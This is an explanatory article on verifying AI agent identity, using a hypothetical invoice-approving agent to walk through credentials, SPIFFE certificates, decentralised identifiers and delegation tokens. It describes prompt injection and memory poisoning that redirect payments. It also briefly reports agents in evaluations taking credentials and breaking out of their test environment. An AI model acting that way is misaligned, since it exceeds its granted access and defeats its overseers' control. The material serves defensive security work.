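# Protecting the identity of AI agents: verifying them, detecting copies, monitoring drift and examining memory

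## What makes an AI agent the same agent, and how its identity is attacked

An AI agent is a language model with instructions, tools, memory and credentials, which a program runs in a loop to carry out tasks. A credential is data, such as a password or a signed token, that supports a claim of identity or permission. Companies now let agents read mail, change records and pay bills. The systems that receive an agent's requests must determine which agent sent them, whom it acts for, and whether it is still the agent that somebody approved. In computer security, an agent's identity is whatever lets them determine this. Investigators also need it to trace a wrong payment to its source, and operators need it to know what to switch off.

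Security engineers have decades of practice in identifying people and servers, but it is unclear what an AI agent's identity should attach to. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) includes among its open questions whether an agent whose memory moves to a new substrate is the same agent, and which of two copies is the original.

### An invoice-approving agent and its parts

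In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer's accounts department uses an agent to approve supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice from a mailbox, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record, and releases the payment through the bank if all three agree and the sum is below €10,000. Anything larger goes to a clerk. The manufacturer rents access to the model from the outside provider that owns it. At the end of the month, up to fifty copies of the agent work through the backlog at once. The head of accounts payable approved the deployment and is accountable for it.

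The manufacturer is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The bank is a relying party, which must decide whether to accept the claim that a payment request comes from this agent. The suppliers are counterparties, and some have their own agents. Kantara Initiative's *The Digital Identity Risk Universe* (2026), a catalogue of identity risks from a digital identity non-profit, distinguishes the roles of the company that deploys an agent, the developer that builds its memory and tool logic, and the provider of the model. These may be three different firms, and each can change the agent on its own.

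| Part | In the invoice agent | Why it cannot carry the identity alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers learned in training) | The provider's general-purpose model | Other customers use the same weights |
| Instructions and configuration | The matching rules and the €10,000 limit | Staff edit them, and text hidden in an invoice can override them |
| Memory | Notes on each supplier, including its usual bank account | Anyone with access can copy or alter the notes |
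| Tools | Mailbox, ordering system, payment interface | Other software uses the same tools |
| Keys | The secret with which the agent signs requests to the bank | They work for whoever holds them |
| Running instance | One process on one of the company's servers | It ends with its task, and fifty may run at once |
| Accountable owner | The head of accounts payable | One person may own several agents, and people change jobs |

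In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) sort similar parts into levels: the trained model, the configured agent, the running process (which engineers call a workload) and the authority a principal has delegated. They locate most identity-related weaknesses in the configured agent. Without changing the model, an attacker can plant instructions in a document the agent reads (prompt injection), steal a credential or misuse a tool.

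### Hashes, keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from data of any length. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. With a modern hash function, nobody can in practice construct different data with the same hash. The manufacturer can record the hash of the approved instruction file and recalculate the file's hash every night. A mismatch shows that the file was edited, but not whether the edit was legitimate.

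A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers. The holder keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key, from which nobody can feasibly work out the private one. A digital signature is a value that the holder computes from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with that private key and that the message has not changed since it was signed. So a valid signature on a payment request shows the bank that something with access to the agent's private key signed it, but not that the agent did.

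The bank still needs to know whose public key it has. It can find out from a certificate, which states that a given public key belongs to a given name and is signed by an issuer the bank already trusts. Certificates usually have an expiry date. A workload certificate identifies a single running process in the same way.

An access token is a string that a server issues and that an agent presents when it calls a service. It usually permits only certain actions for a limited time. Many services accept a token from anyone who presents it, and such a token is called a bearer token. An API key, a fixed string that a program sends to gain access to a service, has the same weakness. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that neither bearer tokens nor static API keys prove identity, because any person or program that obtains one can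 use it. Engineers can instead tie a token to a key pair, so that each use requires a fresh signature and a thief who has only the token cannot use it.

### Why no single part is enough

Suppose the provider replaces the model behind its interface overnight. The agent's key, certificate and tokens remain valid, so it still passes the bank's checks. But the new model may interpret an ambiguous delivery record differently and pay invoices that the old one sent to a clerk. If the key determines identity, this is still the same agent, even though the manufacturer tested it with the old model. Otsuka and colleagues describe the general problem as authenticating the container of an identity rather than its content.

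One response is to tie the agent's identity to its model. Otsuka and colleagues report a proposal that puts a hash of the model's parameters and the software version into the agent's identifier record, so that any modification of the model invalidates the identity. That would catch the overnight update. But every routine update would also produce a new agent, and the manufacturer, which does not have the weights of the model it rents, would have to trust the hash the provider supplies.

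Memory looks like a better candidate, since it is the part most particular to this agent. Suppose, though, that a technician restores a backup of the supplier notes on another server and starts a copy there with the same model and instructions. The copy answers questions about any supplier's history as well as the original does. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) addresses this case. Two copies can hold identical memories and give the same answers about who they are, but only the authorised successor may resume as the agent. In the paper's protocol for moving an agent, a successor takes over at a single promotion point, and any other copy may serve as a replica or a descendant if the owner's policy allows it. Unlike the hash proposal, the paper holds that a change of model need not break the line of succession, provided that the stored substrate and the authority continue. *Persistent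 Identity in AI Agents* (2026) raises a different objection to relying on memory, arguing that an agent with everything in one store loses its identity when that store is damaged. It proposes spreading identity over several anchors. Its software separates identity from memory, but a procedure for verifying identity is still only a proposed extension.

A third difficulty arises at month-end, when fifty replicas, copies that the owner authorised, run under one name and share one key. If one of them pays an invoice twice, the bank's records attribute the payment to "the invoice agent", and nobody can tell from them which process acted or what was in its memory at the time. Revoking the key stops the other forty-nine as well. Giving each instance its own credential would identify which one acted, but the head of accounts payable approved an agent for the year, and an instance that ends after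 one batch cannot be that agent.

In early 2026, standards bodies had not settled what makes an AI agent the same agent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a draft concept for NIST. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, NIST asked industry at the time whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether to tie it to hardware, software or organisational boundaries.

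The most workable answer seems to be to base an agent's identity on a record kept by its owner, rather than on any one part of the agent. The record gives the agent's name, the approved version of each part, and who may change what. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) formalises this record as an "identity contract", which stays separate from the agent's editable memory and procedures, while the model and host computer are replaceable. An authorised update may create a new version of the contract, but an untrusted request must not. There is little evidence for this scheme so far. The paper's benchmark varied the model, but it held the procedures fixed, gave every run fresh memory, and did not follow any agent through a real move.

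On this view, the invoice agent is the same agent if every change since its approval was made by someone entitled to make it. Establishing this requires the record of changes, because inspecting the agent's current parts is not enough. An authorised model update leaves it the same agent but may leave it unfit for its work, so the manufacturer still has to test it again before trusting it with payments.

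### Impersonation, cloning, drift and memory tampering

Impersonation means passing as an agent or person one is not. A thief who finds the invoice agent's bearer token in a log file can use it to send payment requests from his own script. The agent hasn't changed and the token is still valid, but the requests now come from the thief. Agents can also steal credentials. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* recounts how OpenAI agents, during cybersecurity evaluations, found working credentials for the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, shared access information with each other and broke into systems outside their test environment.

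An agent can also impersonate someone without any attack. An agent that works under an employee's account passes for that employee, as NIST points out, and its actions then appear in the logs as a human's. This is common practice. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

A clone is a copy of an agent, or of enough of it to pass for the agent, made without the owner's permission. The original keeps running, so the owner may never notice. If the copier also took the private key, both agents' signatures are equally valid. Without the key, a clone cannot make payments, but it may still convince a supplier who knows the agent only from its correspondence, and an attacker can test forged invoices on it privately to learn which ones get through. A clone can be byte-for-byte identical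 to a replica, which the owner did authorise, so examining the files cannot tell them apart.

Here "clone" always means a copy of an agent. Many writers use the word for an AI imitation of a person, for instance of their voice or manner. The Digital Identity Rights Framework, a set of controls against unauthorised digital copies of people, deals with that kind of clone.

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour relative to its baseline, the recorded behaviour of the approved agent, beyond the variation between runs. For example, the invoice agent might pass 2% of mismatched invoices in March and 9% of comparable ones in June. A model update or an accumulation of notes in memory could cause this without an intruder, while every credential remains valid and the owner stays the same. A single odd approval proves little, because a language model can give different outputs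 for identical inputs. Biometric Update reports that John Fiske, who chairs the Kantara discussion group, uses the similar phrase "identity drift" to mean something else, that an agent's capabilities evolve while its trust and authorisation levels stay the same. This would happen to the invoice agent if somebody added a tool for editing suppliers' bank details and left the old approval in force.

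Memory tampering changes what the agent has stored. In memory poisoning, the variant that matters most here, an attacker plants content that alters the agent's later behaviour. For example, an invoice arrives with small print stating that a well-known supplier has moved to a new bank account, and the agent saves this to its notes. Three weeks later another instance reads the note and pays a genuine invoice into the attacker's account. One line of text has changed, but the model and instructions are the approved ones, the process runs on the right server, and the payment request is signed with a genuine key. Enterprise Security Tech's coverage of *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies, describes much the same outcome, in which compromised agents with excessive permissions approve payments or modify contracts and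 appear legitimate in the audit logs. A nightly hash of the notes is of little use against this, since they change every day in normal operation.

These problems can occur together. A thief with a stolen token might write to the agent's memory, and the first visible symptom might be drift. Fixing one problem does not fix the others, so the operator has to revoke the token to shut out the thief and also remove the false bank account from the agent's notes.

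### Why methods for people and fixed software fit badly

The Kantara Initiative group tried to extend its catalogue of human identity risks to cover agents, but gave up because the differences were too large. A person has one body, which a passport office can photograph and which cannot be in two places at once. Agents, the group notes, can appear quickly in huge numbers, and some last only seconds, so a company's systems may not be able to grant and withdraw permissions fast enough. People can fork or duplicate agents, which makes it unclear who is accountable. Changes to an agent's model, memory, tools or access rights may alter its identity or how much trust it deserves. Agents are also becoming able to present themselves as human. The group compiled its list in early 2026 from its members' judgement and deliberately did not score the risks, so the list is a sound guide to how agents differ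 from people but doesn't show how often those differences cause harm.

Perhaps the plainest difference is how identities are issued. A new clerk at the manufacturer shows an identity document, signs a contract and receives an account. A developer can start a second invoice agent in a minute by copying a configuration file and reusing an API key, and no standard process requires anyone to register it. Companies appear to overestimate how much they know about the agents they run. Biometric Update's *AI agents are already inside your digital infrastructure* covers a survey in which 68% of respondents were highly confident in their visibility into AI agents, even as unknown agents kept turning up.

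Machine identities already outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026). Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million machine identities that found a ratio of 144 to 1. Both figures cover much more than agents, including service accounts and automated workflows, so they measure the load on identity systems and not the number of agents.

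Methods for fixed software fail for another reason, which is that an agent can change while its code stays the same. An ordinary payment program does the same thing with the same input until someone installs a new version, so a hash of its code is good evidence of what it will do. The invoice agent's code can stay the same for a year while its notes grow and the provider changes the model. The agencies that issued the guidance on agentic services recommend that developers give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys and certificates, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*. That would stop different agents from sharing keys, but it would not protect against a false line in the notes. It would also give the company more credentials to retire. An agent that ran for forty seconds can leave behind a key that works for years, and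 the risks Fiske listed include attackers picking up the dormant credentials of decommissioned agents.

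## Giving an agent a verifiable identity

The owner's record of an agent's approved parts helps the bank only if the bank can connect a payment request to that record. To make this possible, the manufacturer registers the agent, verifies that a running process is that agent, and issues the process a short-lived credential. The manufacturer renews the credential while the agent works and revokes it after a theft or when the agent is retired.

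Companies already do most of this for ordinary server software. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) propose reusing the existing standards for agents and then looking for gaps. They treat an agent as another workload, the engineers' term for a running process. They are engineers at AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies, several of which sell identity products.

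### Registering the agent and a responsible person

The manufacturer starts with an entry in a register. For the invoice agent it might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | `spiffe://manufacturer.example/finance/invoice-approver` |
| Responsible person | Head of accounts payable; deputy, the financial controller |
| Purpose | Release payments below €10,000 when invoice, order and delivery record agree |
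| Model | Provider, model name and version |
| Instructions | Version 14, with the hash of the file |
| Tools | Mailbox (read), ordering system (read), payment interface (create payments below €10,000) |
| Permitted runtime | Finance servers, service account `invoice-approver`, container image with a stated hash |
| Instances | At most 50 |
| Certificate lifetime | 1 hour, with renewal after 30 minutes |
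| Review | Every 90 days; the entry lapses unless the responsible person confirms it |
| Outside credentials | API key for the ordering system, which cannot read certificates |

A container image is a packaged copy of a program with everything it needs to run.

Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, which must stay the same for as long as the identity exists because permissions and logs refer to it. In the example, `manufacturer.example` is the trust domain, the set of systems that rely on one issuer, and the rest is a path the manufacturer chooses. The path should leave out anything likely to change. If it contained the model's version, every update would break the permissions the bank had granted.

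The manufacturer should also never reuse a name. If it called a new agent `invoice-approver` in 2028, any permission that the bank had forgotten to remove from the old agent would apply to the new one. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal from Anthropic for platforms that host many agents per customer, prevents this by giving each agent an opaque identifier that the platform may not reassign.

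### Verifying the process and issuing a certificate

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for naming workloads and for the documents that prove those names. SPIRE is open-source software that implements it. A SPIRE server holds the registration entries and the signing key for the trust domain, and a helper program runs on every machine. (SPIRE's manuals call the helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) A certificate reaches the invoice agent in these steps:

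1. *Node attestation.* When a finance server starts, the helper proves to the SPIRE server which machine it is on. On a rented cloud machine it can present a statement of the machine's identity that the cloud provider has signed. On the company's own hardware it can use a key in a security chip or a one-time token.
2. The SPIRE server gives the helper its own certificate and the registration entries for workloads that may run on that machine.
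3. *Workload attestation.* The invoice agent's process asks the helper for an identity through a local connection, without presenting any password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and collects facts about it, such as its user account, the hash of its executable and its container image.
4. The helper compares these facts with the registration entries. An entry is a rule, for instance that a process under the account `invoice-approver`, from the image with the stated hash, has the identifier in the table above.
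5. If the facts match, the helper generates a key pair for that entry and the server signs a certificate with the public key and the identifier. The helper hands the certificate and the private key to the process.
6. Before the certificate expires, the helper obtains a new one with a new key pair.

The agent gets its first credential based on where it runs and what code it runs, so nobody has to put a secret in its configuration file, where a developer could copy it.

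The result is a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document, which can take several formats. The X.509 format is a certificate of the kind that websites use. One issued to the invoice agent at 09:00 would contain the identifier, a public key, the issuer's name, a serial number and an expiry time of 10:00. The agent must use the matching private key each time it opens a connection. The JWT format is a short signed text with the agent's name, the intended recipient and an expiry time. It is easier to pass through proxies, but it is a bearer token, so anyone who obtains a copy can use it until it expires. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards, is developing workload credential formats that avoid this problem by requiring the sender to prove it has the private key.

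Kasselman and colleagues add that the language model must never have access to the credentials, a rule that matters more for agents than for other software. The surrounding program keeps the key and signs requests, and the model only produces text such as "pay invoice 4471". Instructions hidden in an invoice then cannot make the model reveal the key, but they can still make it request a bad payment, which the program will sign unless some other check stops it.

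Attestation in SPIRE covers the machine and the process. It does not cover the model, which runs on the provider's servers where the helper cannot inspect it, or the supplier notes, which are in a database. The proposal also lets each company choose its own checks, which may range from a single piece of platform information to evidence from secure hardware. The bank therefore cannot tell how strict the manufacturer's checks were just from knowing that it follows the proposal.

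### Renewing, revoking and retiring

If a thief copies an instance's certificate and private key at 09:10 and the certificate expires at 10:00, the thief can use the copy for only fifty minutes, even if nobody notices the theft. Kasselman and colleagues therefore offer short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation.

Fifty minutes seems too long to wait for a certificate to expire when the agent releases payments. The manufacturer can delete the registration entry, which stops renewals but leaves existing certificates valid. The bank has to block those by refusing either the certificate's serial number or the agent's identifier, so the manufacturer needs a contact at the bank who can act at any hour. The bank should also close open connections, since it normally checks a certificate only when a connection opens.

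Most agent instances run for seconds or minutes and a few for hours or days, according to *Assembly Required*, an article from the identity professionals' association IDPro. Even a one-hour certificate lasts longer than most instances, and someone who copied its key could keep using it until the certificate expired.

A five-minute lifetime would shrink that window but make the agent depend more on the issuing server. If the server fails for ten minutes, every instance with a five-minute certificate stops paying invoices. Kasselman and colleagues say that automatic, short-lived credentials remove the risk of downtime through expiry, which is true of downtime caused by an administrator forgetting to renew a yearly certificate, but not of downtime caused by a server failure.

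To retire an agent, the manufacturer stops the program, deletes the registration entry, asks the bank to remove the agent's permissions, and keeps the record so that investigators can look up old payments. It also has to cancel credentials that the agent used elsewhere. The proposal allows an agent to exchange its certificate for another credential when an older system cannot read certificates. A key such as the one for the ordering system does not expire with the certificate, so the register lists it.

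### Where the IETF drafts stand

SPIFFE is widely used for ordinary workloads, but the standards for agents are unfinished. The IETF chartered a working group on workload identity, WIMSE, in March 2024. Five of the group's six original milestones were due between November 2024 and November 2025, according to the history in the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*. In June 2026 the IETF still listed seven of the group's drafts and no published standard. By the July meeting, according to the IETF's notes, the credentials draft had reached the group's last call for comments, and a guide to current practice was with the area director, who reviews drafts before the wider organisation does.

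At an IETF meeting in June 2026, Yaron Sheffer supported the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues but said that it felt like a "shopping list of standards". He found it unclear how the WIMSE standards would fit together with OAuth, a widely used standard for granting software limited access. In July the group's chairs had not yet called for adoption, according to their slides for that month's IETF meeting. By 9 September the group had adopted the draft, and the IETF's page for it now marks it as replaced by a working-group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The group will now work on the text and can still change any part of it. The July version was meant to be informational, so publishing it in that form would not have made it a binding standard.

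In June the IETF's OAuth group counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, after a participant had used Claude to find and sort them. One of these, *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), comes from Huawei and discusses giving agents their own identities and credentials.

The bank is particularly interested in how identity works between organisations. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, points out that the existing workload and token mechanisms were designed for a single trust domain. Two SPIFFE users can get around this by exchanging their issuers' public keys, so that the bank accepts names under `manufacturer.example` only from the manufacturer's issuer. Each pair of organisations has to arrange this exchange. Under Carleton's proposal, a service would establish trust in a platform once, using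 the keys the platform publishes, and then accept its agents without registering each one.

### Decentralised identifiers and AgentDID

A decentralised identifier, or DID, is a name that its owner can create without a shared issuer. The owner generates a key pair, derives a name from it and publishes a DID document, which lists the public keys for that name and an address for messages. Anyone can look up the name and fetch the document, often from a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Other parties can then issue verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about whoever holds the DID. For instance, an auditor could state that the invoice agent uses a certain model and has access to a payment tool. The World Wide Web Consortium has standardised both formats.

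*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that is built on these standards. If the manufacturer used it, the owner's procedure would change as follows.

To register the agent, the manufacturer generates two key pairs. It keeps the administrative key, which it uses to change the DID document, and gives the agent the operational key to sign its routine messages. If someone steals the operational key, the manufacturer can use the administrative key to replace it.

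To obtain credentials, the agent sends signed claims to an issuer, which checks each one. The issuer asks the manufacturer to confirm that the agent belongs to it. The issuer also sends the agent a prompt and checks the answer for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the model's provider has built into its text. Finally, it calls the tools that the agent claims to have, runs a standard benchmark and records the score in the credential.

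When the bank wants to verify the agent, it sends a random number. The agent returns its credentials with that number, signed with the operational key. The bank looks up the public key in the DID document and checks the signature and the number. It also checks that the credentials are about this agent, have not expired and come from issuers on its own trusted list.

AgentDID also tests the agent's current state. In one check, the agent must complete a small task with its tools before a deadline. In another, the agent and the verifier each hash their record of the conversation and compare the results. The comparison shows whether the agent has lost track of the conversation after a restart. It would not reveal a false bank account in the invoice agent's notes, because the bank has no copy of the notes to hash.

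Xu and colleagues measured the system on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. Registration took 15.37 seconds on average, and they estimate that it would cost $0.88 on the main network. Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain, and the full exchange took about 13.5 seconds. That total stayed about the same as they increased the number of pairs of agents running at once from one to fifty. At $0.88 each, separate DIDs for the fifty month-end replicas would cost the manufacturer about $44. However, Xu and colleagues begin by asking how to manage millions of agents, and a test with fifty pairs is weak evidence about performance at that scale.

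A larger gap is that the experiments did not test whether an issuer can verify a model. The prototype's issuer fills in a template and signs it, so the timings measure only how long the exchange of messages takes. The watermark check would work for the invoice agent only if the model's provider embedded a watermark and published a way to detect it. The paper's title calls the authentication "trustless", but the security proof assumes that the owner and the issuers act correctly.

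The bank checks expiry dates, but the protocol also has no step for revoking a credential early. The manufacturer could remove a stolen key from the DID document, which should take about as long as registration. However, the prototype keeps DID documents in memory to save time, and a verifier using a saved copy could still accept the stolen key.

Some developers want public registries of agents on a blockchain. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, has one registry for identities, one for feedback from clients and one for the results of outside checks. Each identity is a token that points to a file describing the agent. Owners can sell or transfer the token, so the company behind an agent may change while the name stays the same. Such a registry could help the manufacturer find a supplier's agent, but an entry does not show which program is currently answering.

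### Binding the certificate to tools and model

A plain SPIFFE certificate stays valid when somebody gives the agent a new tool, such as one for editing suppliers' bank details. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, March 2026) calls this silent capability escalation and proposes putting a hash of the agent's capabilities in its certificate.

The issuer lists every tool with its name, its version, a hash of its code and its permissions. It writes the list in a fixed order and format, so that the same tools always give the same text, and calculates

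H(certificate) = SHA-256(list of approved tools),

where SHA-256 is a common hash function. The certificate contains this value alongside the model's provider, name and version. Whenever the agent asks for access, a verifier calculates the hash again from the tools that the agent has at that moment and refuses if the two differ. It also checks the issuer's signature, the agent's permission level and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. Someone other than the agent has to observe the tools, since a compromised agent could simply report the approved list. In Zhou's demonstration a proxy between the agent and its tools does the checking.

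Zhou tested the design in a pipeline of five agents with real model calls. The design, combined with a tamper-evident log and a method for replaying outputs, detected all seven staged attacks and raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs. A comparison system that used only OAuth detected none of the attacks. Because Zhou designed both the attacks and the checks, the results are good evidence that the software works as intended, but weaker evidence that it would detect an attacker who has studied it.

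The hash covers only part of the agent. For a closed-source tool, the issuer can hash only the public description (name, version and interface), so the bank could rewrite its payment service without changing the invoice agent's hash. The hash also includes only the model's name and version. It deliberately excludes memory because the agent's notes change daily.

The hashed fields don't include the agent's standing instructions either. This is a serious omission for the invoice agent, because its instructions contain the matching rules. The manufacturer could add a hash of the instruction file to the certificate. It would be simpler to build the file into the container image whose hash is in the SPIRE entry. Editing the instructions would then produce a different image, and SPIRE would not issue it a certificate until someone updated the entry.

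| Change | Plain SPIFFE certificate | Capability-bound certificate | What the manufacturer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the prompt | Stays valid, unless the prompt is part of the attested image | Stays valid, unless the issuer added a prompt hash | Test and approve the new version, update the record, and reissue if the hash is in the certificate |
| Someone adds or updates a tool | Stays valid | Fails at the next check | Approve the new list and reissue |
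| The provider releases a new model version under a new name | Stays valid | Fails, because the declared model differs | Test the agent again, approve it and reissue |
| The provider changes the model under the same name | Stays valid | Stays valid | Test regularly, since no credential reveals the change |
| The agent saves a note | Stays valid | Stays valid | Protect the notes separately |

Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking less than a tenth of a millisecond. The computing time is negligible, but the design also requires a person or organisation to authorise each change. Ten approvals a week for one agent is enough for people to start approving without looking. Zhou suggests accepting any version within a range, such as every 2.x release of a search tool. That would reduce the work, but it might also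 let through a tampered 2.x release.

Between organisations, this check raises a privacy problem, because the bank would have to see the agent's complete tool list to recalculate the hash. Zhou's alternative uses BBS+, a signature scheme that lets an agent prove selected facts about its certificate and hide the rest. Verification then takes 13.8 milliseconds instead of about 0.1, which hardly matters for a payment.

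### Comparing the options

| Option | Whom the bank must trust | Use across organisations | Time to shut out a thief | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Everyone who has ever had access to the key | Easy | Unlimited, until someone cancels the key | In common use; Kasselman and colleagues advise against it |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | The manufacturer's issuing server and its administrators | After the two sides exchange issuer keys | The certificate's remaining lifetime, or at once if the bank blocks it | Widely deployed for ordinary workloads |
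| IETF agent draft | As for SPIFFE | Under discussion | As for SPIFFE | Working-group draft |
| AgentDID | The owner, the issuers on the bank's list and the blockchain | Part of the design | Probably about 15 seconds, longer with saved copies | Prototype on a test network |
| Capability-bound certificate | The issuer and whoever observes the tools | Possible, with BBS+ for privacy | At the next check after revocation | Research prototype |

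SPIFFE with the instructions inside the attested image looks like the best choice today for the manufacturer and its bank, which have a contract and can exchange keys once. A capability check at the manufacturer's own tool proxy would also be useful and would require no work from the bank. DIDs make more sense when an unknown supplier's agent first makes contact. Even then, somebody the manufacturer trusts must have vouched for that agent, and it is not clear who would do that.

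### An orphaned identity and a shared one

Suppose the head of accounts payable leaves in March and the successor buys a different product. The IT department stops the invoice agent but forgets to close its registration entry. In November an intruder on one of the finance servers starts a program under the old service account. If the entry requires only that server and that account, SPIRE issues the intruder a valid certificate and renews it every thirty minutes, so the one-hour lifetime gives no protection. The 90-day review would have closed the entry by the summer. The manufacturer can act sooner by linking the register to its personnel system, so that a departure suspends the entry until the deputy takes it over.

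Two agents can end up sharing an identity if a developer reuses one agent's setup for another. Suppose a developer builds an agent to answer suppliers' questions about late payments and runs it on the same servers as the invoice agent, under the same account, `invoice-approver`. Both agents use the same program from the same container image, and the program loads their different instructions and tools from a folder. The SPIRE helper detects the same account and image, so it gives the new agent the invoice agent's certificate. The new agent reads mail from anyone. If an email tricks it into requesting a payment, the bank receives a request that appears to be a valid one from the invoice agent, and blocking that identity stops both agents. To prevent this, the manufacturer has to give each agent its own account, image and registration entry.

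The fifty month-end replicas, by contrast, are all the same approved agent, so they can reasonably share its permissions. But SPIRE normally keeps one certificate per entry on each machine, so replicas on the same server also share a key. The manufacturer can instead create an entry for each replica, with a numbered path such as `invoice-approver/17`, and ask the bank to give them all the agent's permissions. The bank's log then shows which replica paid an invoice twice, and the bank can block that replica without stopping the other forty-nine.

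## Checking who an agent is and for whom it acts

When a payment request arrives with the invoice agent's certificate, the bank still has to find out whether the certificate is valid, who the agent is acting for, and whether that party allowed this payment. It can do this in seven checks.

| Check | What the bank does | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Verifies the signature on the request with the public key in the certificate | A request that someone altered on the way, or sent without the key |
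| Issuer | Confirms that it accepts this issuer for names under `manufacturer.example` | A certificate that an attacker issued to himself |
| Freshness | Checks the expiry times and refuses a request number it has seen before | A recorded request that a thief sends again |
| Revocation | Looks up whether the manufacturer has withdrawn the credential | A stolen credential that has not yet expired |
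| Principal | Reads for whom the agent acts and confirms that this party controls the account | Another customer's genuine agent drawing on the manufacturer's account |
| Scope of authority | Compares the action and the amount with the permissions granted | A payment of €25,000 |
| Fit | Asks whether the manufacturer meant to permit this particular payment | A payment of €8,400 to the wrong account |

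A busy server may run the quickest checks first, since an attacker could otherwise overload it with requests whose signatures take time to verify. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), a proposal for controlling automated access to websites, recommends checking the expiry time and the request number before doing any cryptography. The server still can't trust either value until it has verified the signature that covers it.

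Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain*, writes much of this procedure as a function,

Verify(C, π, Δ, P, S) → {true, false},

where C is the set of credentials, π the proof that the sender controls the matching keys, Δ the chain of grants from a trusted party to the agent, P the verifier's policy and S the current revocation status. The policy sets which issuers to trust, which scopes to allow and how much assurance to require. A wrong payment within the allowed scope therefore passes, so fit needs a check of its own.

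### Using someone's login, or acting with a grant

If the invoice agent pays through a clerk's bank login, the bank cannot give the agent a lower limit than the clerk's, or block it without locking out the clerk. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, a login standards body, argues that explicit delegation should replace sharing logins in this way. In delegation, the principal grants the agent limited authority, and the agent's access token names both of them.

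For the invoice agent, the manufacturer's login server could issue this token (with clock times in place of the usual count of seconds):

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "https://api.bank.example",
  "sub": "head-of-accounts-payable",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://manufacturer.example/finance/invoice-approver" },
  "scope": "payments:create payments:read",
  "amount_below_eur": 10000,
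  "exp": "09:30"
}
```

The `iss` field names the issuer, and `aud` names the only service that should accept the token. The first `sub` (subject) field identifies the person whose authority the agent uses, here on the manufacturer's behalf. The `act` (actor) field identifies the agent. The manufacturer and the bank would have to agree on the field for the amount limit. The bank can now record who granted the authority and which agent used it, and it can block the agent without blocking the head of accounts payable. The manufacturer should also tie the token to the agent's key.

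### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Suppose the invoice agent suspects that it has already paid an invoice, and asks a second agent, a duplicate checker, to search the bank's records. The checker needs a token of its own:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "https://api.bank.example",
  "sub": "head-of-accounts-payable",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://manufacturer.example/finance/duplicate-checker",
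    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://manufacturer.example/finance/invoice-approver" }
  },
  "scope": "payments:read",
  "payee": "supplier-212",
  "exp": "09:25"
}
```

The outer `act` names the agent making the request, and the inner one names the agent that passed the task on. The checker's token lets it read past payments to one supplier but not pay anybody, and it lasts five minutes less than the invoice agent's token. If the checker had received a copy of the invoice agent's token instead, anyone who tricked the checker could have made payments.

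Engineers call this narrowing "scope attenuation". If S₀ is the set of actions that the principal allowed and Sₙ is the set that the nth agent in the chain receives, then every step must satisfy Sₙ ⊆ Sₙ₋₁, and no agent may receive a higher limit or a later expiry time than the one before it. Saavedra Martinez's conceptual design would record each step in a signed "delegation grant", so that a verifier could check the whole chain against this rule. Under OAuth's existing token exchange standard, the recipient bases its decision on the subject and the current actor, and treats the earlier actors named in the token as information only. The bank therefore has to trust that the manufacturer's login server narrowed the permissions correctly.

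South compares two ways of doing the narrowing. An agent can ask a central server for a weaker token, as in the example, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay at every step. Or the agent can weaken the token itself, without contacting anyone. In one such format, the macaroon, the issuer computes a first code from a secret key and the token's identifier. To add a restriction, the holder computes

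new code = HMAC(old code, restriction),

where HMAC is a keyed hash, and passes on only the new code. The next agent can add restrictions but cannot remove one, because nobody can feasibly work back to the old code. The bank, which would be the issuer here, repeats the calculation from its secret key and compares the results.

Revocation is the weak point of this second method. If the head of accounts payable cancels the invoice agent's authority at 09:10, no message automatically reaches the agents further down the chain. South points to standards under development that would broadcast such cancellations, and suggests limiting how many times a token can be used as well as how long it lasts. A token limited to three payments can't be used for a fourth, however late the cancellation arrives.

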